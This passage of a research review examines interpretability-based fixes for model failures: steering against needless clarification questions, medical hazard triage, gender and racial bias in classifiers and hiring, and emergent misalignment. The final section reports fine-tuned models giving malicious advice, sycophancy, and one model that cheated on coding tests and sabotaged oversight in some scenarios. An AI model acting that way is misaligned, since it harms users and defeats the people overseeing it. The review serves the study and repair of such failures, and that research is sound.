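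On Gemma, gated steering worked with either direction, but the style direction reduced the overseer's workload by 89%, compared with 63% for the probe's direction. The researchers conclude that the gate makes the fix selective and that the best direction to push depends on the model. If so, steering activations might be unnecessary, because the software could start the reply with the word that introduces an action whenever the gate fires. The researchers didn't test this simpler version, so the study doesn't show that steering is necessary once the gate exists.

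### Localized and ordinary fine-tuning on the same corrections

Gated steering needs probes running alongside the model. To build the correction into the weights instead, Zavattari and colleagues trained two adapters (small sets of added weights) for each model. Both learned from the same mix of corrected replies and examples of good behavior to keep. The localized adapter covered only the layers around where steering had worked, and the ordinary one covered every layer. On Qwen, the localized adapter had 3.3 million trainable weights and the ordinary one had 15 million.

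A run passed if it met four criteria set in advance. The overseer's interventions and its total workload, which also includes the time it spends watching, both had to fall by at least half. The model could lose at most 10 of about 100 useful questions and at most 5 points on a general test.

| Model | Localized: runs passed | Ordinary: runs passed | Main reason for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Ordinary lost 11 to 14 useful questions |
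| Gemma 2 2B | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | Localized never asked anything |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Localized lost 12 to 15 useful questions |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Localized lost 51 to 92 useful questions |
| Phi-4 14B | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Localized reduced the workload too little |

Localized fine-tuning passed in 4 of 13 runs and ordinary fine-tuning passed in 9. Localized fine-tuning consistently did better on Qwen, where ordinary fine-tuning also brought back the habit of asking again after an answer. It did worse on Gemma, OLMo and Nemo. The result for Phi-4 is less clear. Localized runs removed 61% to 91% of all failures, but the model made few errors to begin with, so most of the overseer's workload was watching, which falls slowly even when the model improves.

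An experiment on Gemma suggests why a narrow edit can go wrong. An adapter on three layers couldn't learn the corrections, and one on 8 to 12 layers learned never to ask for clarification. The adapter learned to act on clear requests and still ask about unclear ones only when it covered 18 of the model's 26 layers. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) offers some support from other tasks. Among adapters limited to part of the model, those on late layers were best at learning a new action, while those on middle layers were best at applying it to new cases and limiting it to where it belonged. The main differences between locations largely remained when the researchers matched the adapters' capacity.

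Zavattari and colleagues tried to predict which models would suit a localized edit. Their first rule used the cosine similarity between the probe's direction and the style direction. It was about 0.12 on Qwen, where localization had done better, and 0.52 on Gemma, where it had done worse, so they predicted that low similarity would favor localization. OLMo had the lowest similarity, 0.07, but localization did worse there too.

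They then noticed that steering worked best about halfway up OLMo's layers, compared with about 80% of the way up in Qwen and Gemma. Their second rule was that an edit so low in the model would damage useful questions. Both rules correctly predicted failure on Nemo. On Phi-4, the first rule predicted that the localized edit would pass everything, and the second predicted that it would lose too many useful questions. In the first run, the edit kept enough useful questions but reduced the workload by only 28%, so both rules were wrong. They had agreed in advance not to keep adjusting rules to fit the same few models, so they stopped there.

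Even the success on Qwen doesn't show that the location mattered, because the study reports no random control, which here would be an adapter of the same width on other layers. Training fewer layers may have limited how far the effects of training spread. Wang and Veitch's success with random attention heads is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

Other recent work on localized fine-tuning is also divided. *RESCUE* (2026) fine-tuned only the small circuits that it had linked to recurring mathematical failures, and reports that this corrected the failures with little effect elsewhere. Qwen3 8B's accuracy on a general set of school mathematics problems was 80% before the repairs and 80% to 86% after them. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) predicts that the layers highlighted by activation patching are the worst places for a corrective adapter. It tested five-layer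 adapters throughout five models on reworded mathematics problems, but the results for two of the models were too unreliable to judge. In Phi-3.5, all the adapters in the middle of the network clearly reduced accuracy. The only adapter that didn't reduce it was on the last five layers, where the gain was a negligible 0.2 points. Like the work of Hase and colleagues on facts, these studies give developers no general rule for choosing layers.

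### Emergencies that a medical model missed

Basu and colleagues attempted the hardest of the three corrections. They gave models 400 short medical cases and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed action. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of those contained hazards. The other 200 were real patient messages, and 12 of those contained hazards. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards, but a probe on its activations separated cases with hazards from those without, with an AUROC of 98.2%.

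The researchers describe this as a 53-percentage-point gap between what the model knows and what it does. But the two numbers measure different things. AUROC is how often the probe scores a hazardous case above a harmless one, whereas 45% is the share of hazards detected. The probe may also rely on superficial differences. It already reached 96% at the earliest layer, where activations contain little beyond the words themselves. Most of the hazards came from the physician and most of the harmless cases from patients, so a classifier that recognized only who wrote the message would reach an AUROC of about 83%. The probe clearly found more than that, but its score overstates the model's knowledge of medical danger.

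The researchers tried four ways of using internal information to correct the misses. The first used Steerling-8B, a model designed to pass information through 33,732 named medical concepts, and the other three used Qwen. They ran Steerling on all 400 cases but reported its corrections and lost detections only for the 200 that the physician wrote.

| Intervention | Misses corrected | Detections lost | Net gain |
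|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress hazard concepts (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Suppress random concepts (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Set hazard-related latents to high values | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Patch along a correction direction, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Steer at strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Random direction at strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
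| Random direction at strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |
| Steer at strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |

The Steerling results may be mostly chance. Almost all of Steerling's concept activations are already close to zero, so setting a few random ones to zero should change very little. Yet the model's verdict changed on 55 of 132 hazards. Steerling's answers involve random sampling, and a tiny change can lead to a different answer. If the model had answered every case afresh, with the same 36% chance of detecting each hazard, it would have corrected about 30 misses and lost about 30 detections. The random control came close to those numbers. Running the unmodified model twice would show how much of the effect is chance.

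For the second method, Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on about 63,000 token activations from the study's 400 cases, a very small and narrow sample. The autoencoder wasn't very sparse, with an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 latents active for each token. They found 3,695 latents associated with hazards and set the top 20 to their average level in detected hazards, then to twice that level. Neither setting changed any verdicts, nor did changing random latents.

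They suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But the intervention may have hardly altered the activations, or a software error may have stopped it from taking effect. Replacing activations with an imperfect reconstruction would normally change at least a few answers. The result is weak evidence of what a well-trained autoencoder could do.

Patching and steering gave the best results, and they are nearly the same method. Both add a direction based on the difference between average activations for detected and missed hazards, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23. At strength 5, steering had a net gain of 10 while a random direction had a net loss of 6, which is reasonable evidence that the direction matters. At strength 10, the researchers ran out of computing time for the random control.

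There are several reasons to doubt the gain of 15:

- The researchers built the steering direction from the same 65 detections and 79 misses on which they then tested it, and they describe no held-out set.
- They don't report how steering affected the 256 harmless cases. The unmodified model raised 40 false alarms, and a direction that made every reply sound urgent would correct misses while adding many more.
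- Their software identified detections by looking for phrases such as "call your doctor", and it missed equivalents such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better set of phrases, the unmodified model had missed 39 hazards, not 79.

The last problem affects the steering direction as well as the baseline, because the direction is the difference between replies that the software recognized and replies that it didn't. The direction could therefore partly represent a way of phrasing advice, in which case some of the 19 corrections may be changes of wording in replies that were already safe. Basu and colleagues argue that the problem doesn't bias the comparison, because the same software scored steered and unsteered replies, but consistent scoring doesn't rule out this possibility.

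The gain also depends on how often the model misses hazards. Steering corrects 24% of misses and loses 6% of detections, so at these rates it helps only if the model misses more than about 20% of hazards. With 39 misses instead of 79, the same rates would give a net gain of about 3 detections.

### What separated success from failure

More precise localization didn't lead to better correction. Phi-4's sign errors were the most consistently late and the hardest to flip. The triage probe detected hazards almost perfectly, but steering left three-quarters of the recorded misses uncorrected.

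Phi-4 appears in two of the studies. Steering almost never changed its signs, but it was the easiest model to turn from asking to acting, even with the milder target. Resistance to steering therefore seems to depend on the particular decision and not only on the model, probably because some decisions were closer to begin with. Phi-4 asked needless questions only about a third of the time and showed real uncertainty when it did, whereas it favored its wrong signs by odds of millions to one. Before intervening, a developer can measure how close a decision is by comparing the scores of the two possible outputs.

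The format of the decision probably matters too. A sign is one token, and the agent's first word determines whether it will ask or act, so the researchers knew where to intervene. In triage, the recommendation can appear anywhere in a reply of up to 300 tokens.

The interventions differ most clearly in whether anything restricted them to wrong decisions. Subtracting "minus" had no such restriction and ruined right answers along with wrong ones. Gated steering was restricted, which was possible because Qwen represented how clear a request was separately from its decision to ask. In the triage study, a probe could have served as the gate, because it could flag a likely hazard just as the model was about to offer reassurance, but the researchers steered without using it. A gate would have preserved most of the detections that steering lost and limited false alarms to cases that the probe misjudged.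 If the probe is reliable enough for that, however, a clinic could use it to send flagged cases straight to a nurse, as Basu and colleagues suggest, without changing the model's answer.

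## Reducing gender and racial bias through located components

Bias is harder to spot than a wrong sign or triage decision, which a person can often recognize from a single answer. Each biased decision may look reasonable, and the bias shows only in the difference between groups. But developers can usually name the cue they want a model to ignore, such as a person's gender, which makes it easier to look for inside the model. In the best-known attempt, attribution led to a large improvement on held-out data. Later work showed that deleting a short list of gendered words achieves nearly the same improvement.

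### A classifier that learned gender instead of profession

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. The training data included only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could fit the labels by learning either gender or profession. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

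The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and it read the model's activations averaged over the whole biography. It got 61.9% of professions right, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. Because the four groups are the same size, these two numbers also give the accuracy on each pair of groups. If $P$ is the profession accuracy and $G$ the gender accuracy, then

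$$\text{male professors and female nurses} = P + G - 0.5, \qquad \text{the other two groups} = P - G + 0.5$$

That comes to about 99% for people who fit the pattern in the training data and 25% for people who don't.

The repair method is called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) and has four steps:

1. *Attribution.* The researchers decomposed activations throughout the model into sparse autoencoder latents. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much the classifier's performance on the biased data would change if they set each latent to zero, and kept the 67 latents with the largest effects.
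2. *Judgment.* For each latent, they read the texts that activate it most strongly and looked at which words it makes more likely. One latent responds to female-related words in biographies of women and promotes "husband" and "née", so they marked it as irrelevant to the task. Another responds to "RN" and "nurse", so they kept it. They judged 55 of the 67 to be irrelevant.
3. *Ablation.* They set those 55 latents to zero.
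4. *Retraining.* With the latents still ablated, they fitted the linear layer again on the same biased data.

All figures in the table come from the balanced test set. A gender accuracy of 50% means that the answers reveal nothing about gender.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Based on 20 keywords, no attribution | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
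| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 latents ablated, chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 latents ablated, chosen by people | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

After retraining, SHIFT matched the average accuracy of the classifier trained on balanced data and came within 3 points of its worst-group accuracy. The gap between people who fit the pattern and people who don't shrank from 75 points to 4. Ablating the same number of random latents had no effect, leaving worst-group accuracy at 24.4%. So the choice of latents mattered, and there is no comparable evidence for most of the fixes in earlier sections.

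The researchers wanted to run the same procedure on neurons, but they couldn't tell what the neurons responded to. One, for example, was active at the beginnings and ends of sentences and on words with capital letters. They instead used gender labels from the balanced data to choose the neurons. Although SHIFT didn't have this information, the neuron version did much worse, probably because the neurons that encode gender also encode other information the classifier needs.

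The keyword classifier is the baseline that uses no attribution. It measures how close a biography's activations are to those for 20 words, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and learns only from those 20 numbers. It removed a good part of the bias, but SHIFT did clearly better.

### Why this was a favorable case

The experiment assumes that the developer has no balanced data, which rules out most alternatives to SHIFT. Retraining the last layer, the strongest baseline for image classifiers, requires examples that break the shortcut. Filtering the training data can't help either, because every example supports the shortcut.

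Removing a linear gender direction also fails if the developer has only this dataset. Developers usually find such a direction by subtracting the average activation for women from the average for men. But here all the men are professors and all the women are nurses, so the difference also includes profession, and removing it would damage the distinction the classifier is supposed to learn. A developer could instead find the direction in other text, such as sentences that differ only in "he" and "she". Marks and colleagues didn't include that baseline, which seems to me the most important one missing.

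The other advantage was that people could recognize the shortcut. Raters scored the most influential latents for this task at 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, and the most influential neurons at 36.0. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might have found the latents less clear. The researchers who chose which latents to remove had also built the dataset and knew that gender was the shortcut. In principle, SHIFT doesn't require this knowledge, because a person only has to notice that a latent is irrelevant to the task. The experiment didn't test whether someone without a suspicion would notice, and the user studies of saliency maps suggest that people are much better at confirming a suspected shortcut than at finding one.

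### Deleting the words instead

Many of the 67 latents detect gendered pronouns or names. An Alignment Forum post, *SHIFT relies on token level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, repeated the experiment with different subsets of latents. Ten of the 55 ablated latents come from the embedding, the vectors that represent individual words before the first layer processes them. Ablating only those ten gave 85.6% profession accuracy and 72.3% on the worst group, close to the 88.5% and 76.0% from ablating all 55. Ablating the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

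If most of SHIFT's benefit comes from removing latents for single words, a developer could delete those words from the text instead. The post tests this by removing pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training an ordinary classifier on the same biased selection of people. The classifier reached 93.7% profession accuracy and 89.2% worst-group accuracy, which is as good as SHIFT with retraining, without autoencoders or attribution.

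However, the post got this result with activations from layer 1, whereas the original classifier used layer 4. At layer 4, deleting the words gave only 86.5%, so SHIFT still leads by more than 6 points when both methods use the same layer. A developer without balanced data would have had no obvious way to know that layer 1 works better. Even so, SHIFT's lead is much smaller than the original baselines suggested. The post concludes that Bias in Bios is too easy a test to show whether SHIFT works, not that SHIFT is a bad method.

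### Automating the choice of latents

The slow step in SHIFT is the human judgment. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the person with a language model so that they could use SHIFT to compare autoencoders. When the autoencoder and the classifier read the same layer, the attribution is a simple product:

$$I_a = (d_a \cdot w)\,(\bar a_{\text{pos}} - \bar a_{\text{neg}})$$

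Here $d_a$ is the direction that latent $a$ adds to the activations, $w$ is the classifier's weight vector, and the second factor is how much more active the latent is, on average, for one class than for the other. A latent scores highly only if the classifier is sensitive to its direction and the latent distinguishes the classes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read example texts that activate each high-scoring latent and rated how closely the texts related to gender or to a profession. Its agreement with human labels was moderate (0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

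This worked about as well as human judgment. In the original professor and nurse task, Karvonen and colleagues raised profession accuracy from 59% to 90% with one autoencoder of a newer type, while the original work had used 16. An older autoencoder on the embedding alone reached 86%, which agrees with the later post. For architects and journalists, the best autoencoder raised profession accuracy from 63% to 88%, but identifying it required the balanced test set.

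They also found that classifiers trained on the larger model Gemma 2 2B relied mostly on profession, even though gender predicted the labels equally well. To have something to remove, the researchers changed the training settings until the classifier used both, then ablated profession to improve gender classification. This is fine for comparing autoencoders, but some classifiers built on larger models may have little gender bias to correct.

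Two later studies tried to improve the autoencoders. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) fine-tuned them on text retrieved for its similarity to five of the biographies, to help them learn latents for rarer concepts. Worst-group accuracy after ablation rose from 76.0% to 88.5%, but after retraining the difference was only half a point (89.0% and 89.5%). The larger gain may come partly from how the latents were selected, because Muhamed and colleagues chose the specialized autoencoders' latents using gender labels from the balanced data, while the baseline's scores are identical to those that Marks and colleagues got using human judgment.

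When Muhamed and colleagues cut the ordinary autoencoders to an eighth of their size, worst-group accuracy after ablation fell to 48.6%, and retraining raised it only to 57.1%. SHIFT can remove a shortcut only if the autoencoder has latents for it. When some are missing, retraining on biased data can't make up for them, because the classifier can still use whatever gender information remains.

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combined eight autoencoders, training each new one on whatever the previous ones had failed to reconstruct. They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

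$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{original}}}$$

For professors and nurses, the ensemble scored 0.066 and a single autoencoder with the same total number of latents scored 0.047. On three other pairs of professions, the ensemble scored between 0.013 and 0.045. The ensemble did better than the alternatives, but a score of 0.066 is only about 7% of the possible improvement, which is too little to count as a repair. By the same measure, the original human-guided ablation scores $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9)$, or 0.86. Gadgil and colleagues removed only 20 latents, and their autoencoders covered a single layer, so they may have left most of the gender information in place.

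### Gender bias inside a language model

A classifier's bias comes from the data its developer chose, but language models also pick up biases in pretraining. Researchers began to locate these before sparse autoencoders existed. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses a statistical technique that separates a cause's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but its side effects may also lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease too. In the language model, the intermediate variable is a neuron or attention head.

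Their measure of bias is the probability of the pronoun that goes against a stereotype, divided by the probability of the one that fits it. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, for a ratio of 0.14. If "man" replaces "nurse", the ratio becomes 13.1. The analysis then compares three effects:

- The *total effect* is the relative change in the ratio when the word changes, here $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 93.
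- The *indirect effect* of a head is the change when the prompt still says "nurse" but the head takes the value it would have had for "man". This is activation patching.
- The *direct effect* is the change when the prompt says "man" but the head keeps its value for "nurse".

Vig and colleagues found that relatively few components accounted for much of the gender effect, and that the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total. They also found larger gender effects in larger models. They aimed to explain the bias and didn't try to correct it, so their study doesn't show whether a bias concentrated in a few components is easy to remove.

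*Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) fine-tuned only the components that attribution picked out in GPT-2 small. This reduced gender bias and did less damage to general language ability than fine-tuning the whole model. The damage might have been smaller just because far fewer weights changed, whichever components they were in, as may have happened with the localized adapters in the previous section. Three attribution methods all found heads mostly in the final layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had earlier found them in the middle layers. The paper suggests that the choice of dataset influences which heads the methods select. A developer who fine-tunes heads found with one set of sentences should therefore test for bias with another.

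Newer work on Gemma 2 9B suggests that the best way to choose targets depends on the bias. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) tests whether ablating latents can remove stereotypes while the model still recognizes demographic groups. Ablating latents chosen by attribution reduced stereotypes that link race and gender to professions. For stereotypes about education, choosing latents whose activity correlates with the demographic group worked better.

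### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025) report the strongest result on bias in a practical task in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, but they didn't use attribution to choose their target. They gave language models real résumés and asked whether to interview the candidate. The versions of each résumé differed only in cues to race or gender, such as the name, so any difference in interview rates between them is bias.

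With simple prompts, telling the models not to discriminate was enough to keep racial bias below 2 percentage points in the four open models the researchers tested. The researchers then kept the same anti-bias instructions but added ordinary details, such as a company's name, its location and a description of its culture. Bias in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed 6 to 9 points. Wherever a bias appeared, it favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from the company's description made little difference.

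Asking the models to reason before answering removed the bias, except when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Reading the reasoning didn't help detect the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic cue changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks used labelled contrasts to remove the bias from the open models. They ran the models on a separate set of short, artificial decision scenarios and averaged the activations for each group. To get one direction for race and one for gender, they subtracted one group's average from the other's, divided each entry by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1. While the model reads a résumé, the edit sets every activation's value along each direction to a fixed target halfway between the two groups' averages. Zavattari and colleagues made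 the same kind of edit, with a fixed target, to stop needless questions. In early trials, setting the value to zero worked for two of the models but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, perhaps because zero was far from their activations' normal values.

The edit applies at every layer and every token, so the researchers didn't localize the bias. They needed examples labelled with the attribute they wanted to remove, but they didn't need to know which part of the model used it.

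Racial bias in the realistic settings fell to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all of them. When the prompts had produced no bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. The cost to general knowledge, as measured by the MMLU exam questions, varied by model:

| Model | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92 | 79.82 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.67 | 75.19 |
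| Gemma 3 27B | 77.29 | 76.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.19 | 69.48 |

Prompting is a weak baseline for the tests that used names. If two résumés differ only in the name and pronouns, software that deletes these makes the résumés identical, which removes the bias between them. The same objection applies to the biographies, where software can delete the gendered words.

In a more informative test, Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership in a college's alumni network. The models favored candidates from Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. The edit largely removed this bias too, although the researchers had built the race direction from entirely different data. A college also signals prestige and region, but editing a race direction would be unlikely to correct for those. Hiding such racial cues by anonymizing résumés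 would mean deleting facts that an employer may legitimately want.

### Biases that nobody has labelled yet

The hiring edit has passed harder tests than the other approach. It carried over from artificial scenarios to real résumés, different companies and a cue it wasn't built from. Such edits don't always transfer this well. According to Karvonen and Marks, an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan to erase race from two smaller models cut bias by about half and transferred poorly between prompt templates.

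Removing a direction that separates Black from white candidates gives no reason to expect less bias about age, disability or pregnancy, none of which the study covers. The procedure would probably work for some of these attributes, because a developer can easily write pairs of résumés that differ only in age, for example, and compute a new direction. Each new attribute would need its own test for side effects, and the loss of almost 4 points on Gemma 3 12B after removing just two directions suggests that these effects could add up.

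SHIFT's results on Bias in Bios are weak evidence of how it would handle a bias that isn't expressed in a few obvious words. The automated version also worked on product reviews, where it separated a review's sentiment from the kind of product, but those are again two concepts that anyone can tell apart. SHIFT's main advantage over a labelled direction would be in removing a shortcut that nobody had thought to label. For example, a model trained to score answers might reward agreeing with the user instead of being right. No list of words captures that shortcut, and a developer may have no examples of answers that agree with the user but are wrong, or disagree but are right. *SHIFT relies on token level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* proposes this kind of test and states that nobody was known to have run it. As with the shrunken autoencoders, the bias would stay if the latents for the shortcut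 were missing, and a developer without balanced data would have no test that reveals it.

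## Suppressing misaligned behavior through located features

A developer who wants to remove hiring bias knows which cues to look for, such as a candidate's name. Some misbehavior has no obvious cue because training on one subject affects everything the model does. Researchers have looked for the cause of such misbehavior by comparing a model's activations before and after that training. They found latents that strongly affect the behavior, but fine-tuning on about a hundred good examples also removed it, without any attribution. The best-controlled results come from using located latents during training to keep the model from learning the behavior.

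### From bad advice to broad misbehavior

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer 6,000 coding requests with insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Rosser and Lee produced the same effect with risky financial advice. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance.

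In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the original GPT-4o suggested freelancing and selling valuables when a user asked for ten quick ways to make money. After training on wrong car-maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

Wang and colleagues tested each model on 44 prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The misalignment rate was 0% for the original GPT-4o, 17.7% for the model trained on insecure code, and 61.5% for the one trained on subtly wrong health advice. Training on correct answers didn't cause misalignment. In mixed datasets, misalignment became noticeable when about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

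Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining. Strengthening a malicious or sarcastic character makes wrong advice more likely, which lowers the training loss, but that character also behaves badly on other subjects.

### The toxic persona latent

To find such characters inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents:

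1. They ran GPT-4o on the 44 prompts before and after the bad training, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had increased.
2. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents at a fixed strength, and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
3. For each of these, they found the greatest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They then kept the ten latents with the largest effects.
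4. They read the texts that most activated each of the ten.

The most powerful latent was number 10 in the first ranking. It responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" latent. Steering the original GPT-4o toward it raised misalignment from 0% to 57%. Steering misaligned models away from it almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but was less effective in the model trained on bad legal advice.

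The 57% may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the latent using the same 44 prompts. The latent also reproduces only part of what the bad training did. In a wider set of tests, steering toward it made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts 54% of the time but never made it get facts wrong, whereas the models trained on bad advice got facts wrong 61% to 92% of the time.

The latent looks more useful for detecting a problem. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. It also rose in a GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. That model's misalignment score was 0% on the 44 prompts, but it sabotaged oversight in 45.7% of separate scenarios, compared with 22.9% for a model trained on honest solutions.

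The training that causes misalignment also weakens some latents, and restoring one of them worked better than suppressing the toxic persona. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes this latent, whose activation fell the most and which is normally most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Steering toward it reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models, and less than 1% of answers were incoherent. Every other latent that reduced misalignment made the answers less coherent.

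OpenAI doesn't report how this affected other abilities. Strengthening the latent made answers clear, neutral and practical, while weakening it made them whimsical, so permanently strengthening it might make the model worse at creative writing.

### Choosing latents by attribution

Ranking latents by how much they changed in training can highlight ones that don't affect the behavior, and it requires a well-behaved version of the model for comparison. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) avoided both problems by comparing good and bad completions from a single model.

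They studied two cases. In the first, a model trained on inaccurate health information had become broadly misaligned, and they collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned completions, each pair from the same prompt. In the second, a model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they collected 148 pairs. For each latent, they used the first-order estimate to approximate how much the latent raised the probability of each completion, compared with replacing its activation with its average over many prompts. They then subtracted the good completion's estimate from the bad one's and averaged the differences over the tokens of each prompt and over all pairs.

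Both completions follow the same prompt, so a latent's activation is the same for both and only the gradients differ. A latent gets a high positive score if it is unusually active on the prompts and pushes the model toward the bad completion rather than the good one.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing took the 100 latents with the highest attribution scores and the 100 whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They steered with each latent and had GPT-5 grade the new completions. In both cases, the attribution list contained more latents that could reduce or induce the bad behavior, and the average effect was larger. They also plotted the typical range of effects for random latents as a control.

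Attribution did better because activation differences pick up everything that differs between the two models. A latent for medical vocabulary, for example, might become much more active after training on health advice without making any answer more malicious. Attribution would score it near zero, because changing the latent would affect the good and bad completions about equally. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation differences to do even worse when training covers many behaviors at once.

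The same latent ranked first on the attribution lists for both misalignment and undue validation. It responds to heated political argument and promotes words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable", so the researchers called it the "provocative" latent. Steering toward it increased misalignment by 53% and undue validation by 40%, more than any other latent on either list. They found this overlap surprising and didn't explain it. One possibility is that malicious answers and excessive agreement are both extreme responses, and the latent makes a model more extreme in general.

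Those two increases come from making a well-behaved model worse, which is easier to demonstrate than a repair. The study provides good evidence that attribution selects causally relevant latents better than activation differences do. It doesn't establish a usable fix, because it doesn't measure steering's side effects on other abilities or compare steering with retraining.

### Retraining on 120 correct examples

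Wang and colleagues had already tested a simple remedy that needs no attribution. They took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it further on secure code. Misalignment fell from 17.7% to 0.1% after 120 examples, and the remaining 0.1% was a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced misalignment to 0.5% after 140 examples.

This is about as good as the best steering results, and the retrained model needs no intervention while it runs. But some other kinds of misbehavior hadn't fully returned to normal after 180 training steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so unrelated good examples seem to suppress the broad misbehavior more than they undo the original training.

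Wang and colleagues retrained only the insecure-code model, which was much less misaligned than the models trained on bad advice. Restoring the assistant latent worked on all of these models. Neither study made a fair comparison, which would apply both remedies to the same models and measure the same side effects.

### Removing or supplying a direction during training

A developer who knows in advance which trait to prevent can use its direction during fine-tuning. Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. CAFT removes an unwanted concept's directions from the model's activations during training, much as Anders and colleagues removed a shortcut's direction from an image classifier. Training can't lower the loss by strengthening the removed directions, because they no longer affect the output. After training, the developer stops removing them.

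Preventive steering instead adds a vector for a trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterward. In 2025, Chen and colleagues computed these "persona vectors" for traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by taking the difference between average activations on replies that show the trait and replies that don't. Because the vector already makes the model show the trait, fine-tuning changes the weights less toward producing it.

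Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested this on three models. Fine-tuning on sycophantic or hallucinated replies raised the trait scores to between 89% and 100%. The table shows the scores with the strongest preventive steering, and how often the models fulfilled harmful HarmBench requests with and without steering.

| Model | Sycophancy, steered (%) | Harmful requests fulfilled, sycophancy data (%) | Hallucination, steered (%) | Harmful requests fulfilled, hallucination data (%) |
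|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9 | 8.2 → 11.9 | 94.6 | 61.0 → 22.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.8 | 20 → 14 | 77.3 | 72.3 → 4.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 76.4 | 48 → 48 | 70.0 | 91.2 → 6.3 |

Only sycophancy in Llama fell by more than half. General knowledge scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of steering strengths, and the answers stayed coherent, so a developer who checked only knowledge and coherence would have found no side effects. But the hallucination vector changed how often models refused harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination. Training on hallucinated replies had made the models much less likely to refuse, and steering may have prevented some of that loss. This change made the models safer, but sycophancy steering made Llama slightly less safe on the same test. Each result comes from one training run, and there was no random vector for comparison.

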